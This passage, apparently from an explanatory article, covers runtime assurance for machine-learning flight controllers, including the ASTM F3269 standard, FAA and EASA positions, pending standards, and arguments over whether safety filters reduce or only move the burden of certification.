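| Independent check that catches 99.9% of shared faults | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

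Even the last of these is slightly over the limit, so the filter would have to improve a little too.

Tests are unlikely to reveal the shared fault, which causes only one in a thousand of the primary controller's dangerous commands. In 30,000 hours of flying, the chance of seeing it is about 0.3 percent. Showing through testing alone that shared faults are rare enough would again take billions of hours, so engineers have to rely on analysis and on physically separating the components.

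Sensors are the obvious shared cause of failure, as in the DART spacecraft's collision, but a shared power supply, processor, terrain map, mistaken specification or set of training data can also cause one.

A filter that rarely acts can also break without anyone noticing. Suppose its hardware fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the crew tests it only before each ten-hour flight. On average it is broken for 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, five times the allowance of one failure in 100,000 demands. Testing every two hours would reduce that to 10⁻⁵, but hardware failures would still use the whole allowance and leave none for software errors. Filters held to this allowance therefore need to test themselves almost continuously.

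### ASTM F3269

The standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) marks the changes between the two editions. The standard surrounds an untrusted "complex function", such as a neural network, with four kinds of trusted component:

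- The *input manager* validates the incoming data, for example by checking that independently measured speed and position fit a known model of the aircraft's motion.
- The *safety monitor* looks for misbehaviour and selects who should be in control.
- The *switch* carries out that selection.
- One or more *recovery functions* keep the aircraft safe or bring it back to safety.

A safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop these four components. If a filter failure could destroy the aircraft, the strictest level generally applies.

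F3269 distinguishes the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the drone example, the building is the limit and 58 metres is the threshold. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, whatever the complex function did.

The 2021 edition is broader than the first:

| | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Mainly unmanned | Written with unmanned aircraft in mind, but may suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems |
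| Complex function | Software whose behaviour is hard to predict | Any software or hardware that lacks accepted design assurance, including off-the-shelf parts |
| What the monitor watches | The state of the aircraft | The behaviour of the aircraft, the complex function or both |
| People | Their response time counts towards the recovery time | A person may serve as the complex function or as a recovery function |

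The revision also introduced *coverage*, the conditions under which the monitor can detect a danger and a recovery function can deal with it. An F-16 that is too slow to pull up is outside coverage even if the monitor detects the ground correctly.

Under another change, the 2021 edition applies to aircraft with multiple runtime assurance systems only if those systems do not compete to supply the same output. It therefore does not cover two separate filters that both command the elevator, and the designers would have to combine them into one system with several recovery functions.

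F3269 does not cover the integration of hardware and software, and following it does not automatically certify an aircraft. The designer turns its provisions into requirements for a particular aircraft and then has to verify those requirements. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explain the reasoning behind the revision, include engineers from the FAA and Boeing, but this does not mean the FAA has accepted the standard as sufficient. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, now called *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active, and no later edition appears to have replaced it.

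### Where the regulators stand

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats runtime assurance as a subject for research. It raises the questions of whether the monitor's model is correct, how much confidence the backup deserves, and why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the primary controller. The last question is easy to answer for a pull-up or an emergency stop, because neither can complete a flight. If the backup could fly the whole route, the applicant would have to show that the untrusted controller is worth the added risk and complexity.

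The roadmap scheduled its runtime assurance research for the end of 2025 and its first position papers on specific uses of machine learning for early 2026, but gave no date for general guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research from 2021 to 2024, assessed runtime assurance among other methods and concluded that certification processes still need significant advances.

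Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try a different kind of argument in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA that does not represent its policy. They consider a hypothetical system in which neural networks use cameras to line an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown, and they assume it needs level A, the strictest level of assurance. Their argument has to establish *intent* (the specification describes what people want), *correctness* (the system meets the specification) and *innocuity* (anything else the system does is harmless). The FAA roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI, and a runtime filter could supply some of the evidence for it.

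The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the rules address systems that assist people or collaborate with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In a 2026 paper, EASA lists performance monitoring as one kind of evidence about a network, alongside robustness tests, controls on training data and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment, so monitoring does not replace the other evidence.

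SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, and it has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE at one point targeted the end of 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) later gave June 2026. It is unclear whether they met that date. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It will therefore not cover controllers that learn by trial and error, for which researchers developed shields. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate report on this method, reinforcement learning, for mid-2027.

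No civil authority appears to have publicly given certification credit for runtime assurance of a learned flight controller. Such credit would mean accepting weaker evidence about the controller because a filter is present. Airliners have certified envelope protection, but a trained pilot supplies the commands it limits. The FAA settles the criteria for each new project in project-specific papers, so it may have given such credit without announcing it.

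### Does the burden shrink or move?

Supporters argue that runtime assurance makes certification less burdensome. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but says the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. ASTM adds that developers can improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. The test figures also support this view, since developers can complete 30,000 hours and 300,000 recoveries but not three billion hours.

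Sceptics reply that the hazard list, the sensors and the backup then become the hard parts to verify. Suppose one percent of the primary controller's dangerous commands lead to a hazard that nobody listed. The filter would not block these commands, so the accident rate would be at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁹, the list would have to include the hazards caused by all but one in 100,000 dangerous commands, even with a perfect filter. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate that for a controller whose behaviour they cannot predict.

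The runway system's monitor, like the one for the taxiing network TaxiNet, would need a position source independent of the networks. If that source were as accurate as the networks, it could also be used to steer the aircraft, which again raises the FAA's question of why the backup is not the primary controller. The backup is also a problem, because it has to keep an aircraft rolling at high speed on the runway while it stops.

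AVSI, an aerospace research consortium, has asked whether Simplex monitors can work for every application of machine learning, and when they cannot. The answer probably depends on whether judging safety is easier than doing the task. For a fighter that must avoid the ground, judging safety is much easier, because the hazard is physical, the map is independent of the pilot, and one short manoeuvre is usually enough. The filter therefore reduces the amount of verification needed. For a network that perceives the world, judging whether it is right can be as hard as the task itself, so the filter mostly shifts the work of verification from the network to the monitor.

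### When to leave the filter out

Besides advising designers to prefer a simple or fully verifiable controller, Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter may be a needless complication if a failure would threaten neither safety nor the mission. For example, a drone does not need a filter for sorting photographs after landing.

For a dangerous machine, runtime assurance is also unsuitable as the main safety argument if

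- the machine cannot reach a safe state in the time available,
- the filter has no trustworthy information of its own about the hazard,
- nobody can define the hazard well enough for a monitor to detect it, or
- the primary controller needs rescuing too often.

The last condition matters because each recovery is another chance for the filter to fail. The 2017 edition of F3269 warned that repeated recoveries in one mission may mean the complex function is not working properly.

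If engineers trust the flight controller but not the software that gives it targets, they can use a *reference governor*, which changes unsafe targets before the controller acts on them. For example, if the software requests an altitude below the permitted minimum, the governor might replace it with the minimum. The trusted controller flies the aircraft throughout, so no backup has to take over in an emergency.
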